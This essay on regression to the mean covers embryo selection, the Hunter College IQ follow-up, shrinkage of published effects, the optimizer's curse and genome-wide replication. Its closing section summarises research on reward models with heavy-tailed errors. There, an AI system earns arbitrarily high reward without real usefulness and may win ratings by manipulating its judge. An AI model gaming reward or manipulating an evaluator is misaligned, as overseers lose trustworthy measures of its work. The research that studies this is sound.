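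Gwern's formula gives almost the same answers from the same inputs, so the two agree on the statistics of selection. The table shows the formula's results in IQ points, before any IVF losses.

| Variance explained | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Best score in early 2016 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 4.9% | 2022 score | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 14% | Ceiling from siblings | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 33% | Gwern's ceiling | 7.1 | 9.4 |

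The main dispute is about the ceiling. Gwern's estimate comes from unrelated people, whose genes can correlate with upbringing and social class. Parents choosing among their own embryos can't benefit from those correlations, so the sibling estimate is more relevant. But it may be somewhat low, because noisy tests understate the genetic effect. Gwern notes that a short test used in one of the largest studies has a reliability of only 0.65. If the sibling estimate relied on tests that noisy, the true ceiling would be about 22% of the variance, or 7.6 points from ten embryos.

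The same problem affects existing scores. By 2018, some explained 11% of the variance in IQ in the general population, which would suggest a gain of 5.4 points from selecting among ten embryos. Gwern quotes a 2018 study of education in which genetic effects were about 40% smaller within families. A similar reduction for IQ would cut the gain to 3.2 points, close to Gusev's figure.

Gusev compares his 6-point gain with the 8 points by which one person's scores typically differ between two sittings a month apart. This shows that parents could never tell whether selection had worked for their own child. But it doesn't make the average gain smaller, because this noise averages out over many children.

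Gusev also cites a 2019 paper by Karavani and colleagues, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. By his summary, they derived the expected gains from breeding theory, found that extra embryos added little, and confirmed the theory with data from large families. Gwern replies that their results are similar to his essay's and that they merely interpret them more pessimistically. That's fair, but Gwern's own verdict isn't much more enthusiastic. In the essay, he calls this kind of selection "more or less trivial in consequences" and expects it never to gain more than about 0.5 SD.

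### Diseases and side effects

The same shift can look much more impressive when the outcome is a disease. In Gusev's example, parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 9% of the variance in body mass index (BMI). This lowers the child's BMI by only a point or two, but it lowers the risk of a BMI above 40 by nearly 45%, because most people above that cutoff are only just above it. Someone whose BMI drops from 41 to 40 is hardly healthier. For a disease such as cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have, the lower risk would be a real benefit.

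Gwern's example is schizophrenia, which affects about 1% of people. Allowing for losses during IVF, selecting embryos on a score that explains 7% of the variance in risk would lower the average risk by 0.04 SD. Gwern writes that this would reduce the rate from 1% to about 0.8%, but the accompanying code gives 0.9%, a reduction of 10% rather than 20%. That is still more than the reduction of about 5.6% that the breeder's equation predicts if nobody with schizophrenia had children for a generation. The difference arises because a score can also rank the many people who fall below the threshold for diagnosis.

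Selecting on one trait also changes any trait that shares its genes. Gusev calculates that using a perfect score for education to choose the best of ten embryos would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, since the genetic correlation between education and bipolar disorder is 0.28. This example contradicts Gwern's claim that good traits "invariably" go with other good traits genetically, and Gwern mentions this link in the same essay. Gwern's better answer is to select on a weighted sum of many traits, as cattle breeders do. This can limit the harm, but only for traits that have a usable score.

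### Evidence from selected children

Nearly all of these gains are estimates from models. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and says that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. According to Gwern, the first baby from an IVF cycle that used polygenic scores was born in mid-2020. The oldest such children are therefore about six, too young to provide evidence about adult intelligence, income or most of the diseases that companies screen for.

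*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* looked at breast cancer scores in families and in embryos from couples who were testing for serious inherited conditions. Scores usually differed only modestly between embryos. Choosing by score instead of by the usual quality grade typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points. The study modelled these choices and didn't follow any children, so it can't show whether the difference would affect their health.

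## How far should a striking score or research result be discounted?

Hunter College Elementary School in New York admits children at about age five based on their IQ scores. In 1988, Rena Subotnik and her colleagues surveyed people who had attended between 1948 and 1960. Of about 600 former pupils, 210 replied. Their mean IQ as young children had been 157. By middle age, over 80% had at least a master's degree, and 68% of the men had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine.

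But *Genius Revisited*, the book the researchers published in 1993, reported "no superstars". They concluded that a high childhood IQ doesn't predict great achievement well, and that motivation and social skills probably matter more. They also wondered whether the school had dulled its pupils' ambition.

Gwern's essay about the book, *Genius Revisited Revisited*, argues that most of these pupils never had adult IQs near 157. IQ at five correlates only about 0.5 to 0.6 with adult IQ, partly because early tests favour children who simply develop fast. Both scores have the same SD, so the correlation is the slope of the regression line:

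expected adult IQ = 110 + 0.5 × (157 − 110) = 133.5

Gwern assumes a mean of 110 for the population that most of the pupils came from. With the usual mean of 100, the estimate would be 128.5. Even that may be slightly high, because the book puts 157 at about 3.5 SD above the mean, which implies a test with an SD of 16. Converting to the usual 15-point scale lowers the estimate to about 127. With a correlation of 0.6 and a mean of 110, it would be 138.

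The psychologist David Lohman estimated that about 25% of four-year-olds who score 130 or more would do so again at 17. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 between the two ages implies 24% and a correlation of 0.5 implies 18%, so his estimate fits the upper end of Gwern's range better.

The sample was also too small to show much about genius. Gwern puts the American rate of Nobel Prizes in science at perhaps one per million people. If Hunter pupils were a hundred times as likely to win one, we'd expect 0.06 winners among 600. Even if we expected one winner, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none.

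Regression therefore makes the lack of superstars unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the school was harmless. A school that dulled ambition would probably have produced no Nobel laureates either. The book reports no adult IQs, so nobody can check whether scores fell as predicted. Regression also can't explain why pupils with similar adult IQs had different careers.

Gwern also compares the elementary school with Hunter College High School, which tests children at about 11, when scores are more stable. Gwern found Wikipedia entries for 96 alumni of the high school and five of the elementary school, and calculated that the high school's graduates were about eight times as likely to have one. This matched Gwern's estimate that eight times as many of them would keep an IQ above 157.

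The match is weaker than it looks. The figure of eight seems to come from an earlier count of three elementary alumni. With five alumni, and 3.5 times as many high school pupils as elementary pupils, the ratio is about 5.5. Gwern also had no IQ data for the high school and assumed a mean of 157. He assumed a correlation of 0.95 between IQ at 11 and adult IQ, which is implausibly high for actual scores. Scores typically differ by 8 points between sittings a month apart, which implies a correlation below 0.9.

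### Believing half of a result

Research results regress for the same reason. Eric Neyman imagines a government that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1, and each trial adds noise with the same SD. The measured results have a variance of 2, half of which is noise, so the best estimate of an intervention's true quality is half its measured result.

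The best of 2,000 draws averages about 3.4 SD above the mean. Measured results have an SD of 1.41, so the top result will be about 4.9, but the intervention that produced it will be worth only about 2.4 on average. The best intervention available is worth about 3.4, so the government loses about 1 point because it can't tell which one that is. Quadrupling the size of every trial would halve the SD of the noise and raise the winner's expected value to about 3.1.

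### Which average?

The rule moves a result towards an average, so somebody has to choose which average to use. Kelley's formula is the same rule, using the average of the group that the case comes from. Equal results from groups with different averages should therefore get different estimates. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) repeated studies from six fields and found a median correlation of 0.11 in education and 0.05 in political science. Suppose these are the average true correlations in the two fields, and that results in both have a reliability of 0.5. If a new study reports a correlation of 0.30, the estimate should be 0.205 in education and 0.175 in political science.

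A political scientist could object that this discounts good work because of other people's mistakes. The formula is right on average if we know only the field and the result. But we usually know more, such as the sample size and whether the researchers chose their analysis in advance, and we should use that too. The group also matters less when the measurement is more reliable. With a reliability of 0.9, the gap between the two estimates falls from 0.03 to 0.006.

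The group averages are also uncertain. Tyner and colleagues repeated only 13 papers in education and 15 in political science, and replication rates didn't differ significantly across the six fields. We should therefore shrink the fields' averages towards the overall median of 0.10, which brings the two estimates closer together.

The objection is stronger when the cases are people. Gwern notes that employers who learn to make this correction may end up discriminating statistically. An accurate average prediction can still be unfair to an applicant, and a school or employer can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid judging people by their group. Gwern's own example judges the Hunter pupils by their group, using an average of 110 estimated for Jewish people. Only about 62% of the pupils were Jewish, so even on Gwern's assumptions the right average would be nearer 106. The families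 who applied may also have differed from the wider Jewish and non-Jewish populations.

### The noisiest option looks best

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if you choose the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has noise with an SD of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

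The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If the three true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's original figure of 0.22 after a reader found an error in their simulation. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time.

The curse is most damaging when some estimates are much noisier than others. In another of Neyman's examples, the noise has an SD of 1 in 1,000 trials and an SD of 3 in another 1,000. The table shows the top result in each group, and what happens if the interventions in the noisier trials are better by 1 on average.

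| Trials | Reliability | Top measured result | Its expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise SD 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Noise SD 3 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Noise SD 3, average quality 1 higher | 0.1 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

Someone who ranks interventions by their raw results will almost always choose one from a noisy trial, and will get less than half the benefit of the top intervention from a precise trial. The top precise result is the better choice even when the interventions in the noisy trials are better on average.

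Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate according to its noise before choosing. This leaves the ranking unchanged if the estimates are equally noisy and share the same average, but otherwise it can change the winner. If the model is correct, the winner's adjusted estimate needs no further discount, because it is already the expected true value given the data.

### Mistaking regression for an effect

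One of the fallacies on Gwern's list concerns placebos. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, so they will usually feel better later whatever they take. A trial that compares a drug with a placebo allows for this, since both groups regress. But the placebo doesn't cause all of the improvement in the placebo group, so researchers need a third, untreated group to measure its effect. Gwern asks whether placebo effects are "just regression to the mean". Regression theory alone can't settle this, but comparing the placebo group with the untreated group can test it.

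Evaluations without a control group have the same problem. *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a health programme for older lesbian women. Its evaluators called it effective after the participants who had walked least at the start later recorded many more steps. Halliday and colleagues objected that regression explained at least part of the increase. If step counts before and after a programme correlate at 0.7, for example, the lowest third will rise by about a third of an SD even if the programme has no effect. The programme may still have worked, but the study couldn't show that without a control group.

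A less obvious error is to control for a badly measured variable. Suppose ability raises exam marks, and owning books correlates 0.5 with ability but has no effect on marks. If researchers could control for ability perfectly, owning books would not predict marks. If they use an IQ test with a reliability of 0.8, a quarter of the original association between books and marks will remain.

Kelley's formula explains why. Among people with the same IQ score, those who own more books come from a group with higher average ability, so their scores regress towards a higher mean. They are more able on average, and the analysis wrongly attributes the difference to the books. A larger sample only makes this false effect look more certain. Gwern gives a newer example, in which researchers claim to have controlled for genetics by including a polygenic score. The score usually captures much less than half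 of the genetic variance, so much of the genetic influence remains uncontrolled and can look like an effect of the environment.

### Why published effects shrink

Journals prefer statistically significant results, which is a form of selection. Suppose a true effect equals one standard error, the SD of the noise in its estimate. A study will find a significant positive effect only if its estimate is above 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 17% of the time. Estimates above that threshold average about 2.5 standard errors, or two and a half times the true effect. This exaggeration happens even without cheating, and researchers who try many analyses and report the best one make it worse.

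Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used 23,747 results of randomised medical trials to estimate how much such results exaggerate true effects. The typical trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. An estimate that was only just significant exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 1.7, so it should be discounted by about 40%.

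Tyner and colleagues found a larger drop when they tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, and about 49% of the papers replicated, judged by the usual test of statistical significance. They expected some regression because they had chosen only positive results. But about 90% of the published claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant, so most of the selection must have happened before they chose which claims to test.

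Cutting every published correlation by 60% would be a poor rule, though, because some claims are probably false and others nearly right, and the medians don't show which are which.

The replications had a median power of 99.6%, meaning that they were almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original estimate. Comparing this with the 49% doesn't establish that something else went wrong. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) calls such comparisons ill-founded, partly because selection has already inflated the original estimates. This inflation can matter a lot. For a set of economics experiments whose replicators aimed for 92% power, the model in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) predicts a replication rate of only 57%.

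### Do genetic findings replicate as expected?

Genome-wide studies test millions of genetic variants for links with a trait and report only those that pass a very strict threshold. This guarantees a winner's curse, meaning that the reported effects are too large on average. Gwern argues, against critics of the field, that the reported links still replicate about as often as expected given statistical power and regression to the mean.

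Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested this on 100 papers. Taken at face value, the reported effects implied that 1,498 of 1,652 links would replicate. Correcting for the winner's curse reduced the prediction to 888, and 793 did replicate. In the 39 papers that reported sample sizes accurately and used people of similar ancestry in both stages, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457.

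*Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* (January 2026) also supports Gwern. The study looked for genetic links with lipoproteins, the particles that carry fat in the blood, and tried to replicate them in up to 43,214 people of diverse ancestry. Among the links that the replication had more than 80% power to detect, 140 of 163 links with single measurements replicated (86%), as did 185 of 228 links with ratios between measurements (81%). This was a fairly easy test, since earlier studies had linked all of these genetic regions to blood fats. The average power must have been above 80%, so the ratios may have replicated slightly less often than predicted.

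Other genetic studies do much worse. *Widespread recessive effects on common diseases* (2025) reports genetic links to disease found among 44,000 British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. By its estimate, 129 of the 133 links should have replicated in a Finnish sample, but only 30 did. The paper concludes that its threshold was too lenient for the number of diseases tested. A stricter threshold raised the ratio of actual to expected replications from 23% to 44%.

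Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, found that the winner's curse alone often can't explain failed replications, because confounding can differ between the original study and the replication. In a study of African American women, only 18% of the genetic links to height replicated, far fewer than the winner's curse would predict. Gwern's claim therefore holds for well-matched studies with strict thresholds, but not for every genome-wide study.

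### When a higher result deserves less belief

All of these corrections require knowing something about the noise. Suppose the government in Neyman's example loses track of which of its 2,000 trials have noise with an SD of 1 and which have an SD of 3. The interventions have the same average quality in both groups. The expected true quality is then 0.64 for an intervention with a result of 2.5, but only 0.52 for one with a result of 4.5, because the higher result has a 96% chance of coming from one of the noisier trials, compared with 61% for the lower one.

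The estimate eventually rises again, reaching about 1 for a result of 10, because no trial in this example has noise with an SD above 3. Neyman also considers a case in which the noise's SD has no upper limit. The estimate then peaks at only 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and any higher result gives a lower estimate.

For a similar reason, correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010) show this with a model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, and report consistent data from two lab experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one occurs.

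Suppose two forecasters see the same signal, which is half noise. The careful one halves it, as the regression rule requires, and the careless one reports it in full. The careless forecaster will correctly predict over a hundred times as many booms of 3 SD or more as the careful one, but will make larger errors overall. To judge forecasters fairly, we need to look at all their predictions.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) examines what happens when we select ever more strongly on a proxy that equals the true value plus an independent error. If extreme errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, the expected true value keeps rising as long as true values have no ceiling. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much lighter tails, the expected true value eventually falls back to what it would be without selection.

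When errors are normally distributed, huge errors are so improbable that a very high result probably reflects both a fairly large error and a fairly high true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more likely to explain such a result. For example, if true values are normal with an SD of 1 and errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, the expected true value is about 0.75 for a result of 2.5, but only about 0.2 for a result of 10.

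*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to reward models, which learn from human feedback to score an AI system's output. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was before training. A reviewer of the 2023 essay doubted that errors are independent of true values in such cases, because a proposal might win a high rating by cleverly manipulating the judge, which isn't random noise. Thomas and Kwa had listed independence among their unrealistic assumptions.

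Discounting a result too much is also a mistake. If true values have much heavier tails than the errors, an extreme result needs hardly any discount. Suppose a few health interventions really are 10 SD better than average, and the noise in each trial is normal with an SD of 1. About 95% of trials of such an intervention will give a result between 8 and 12. Neyman's rule of believing half the result would cut a correct estimate from 10 to 5.
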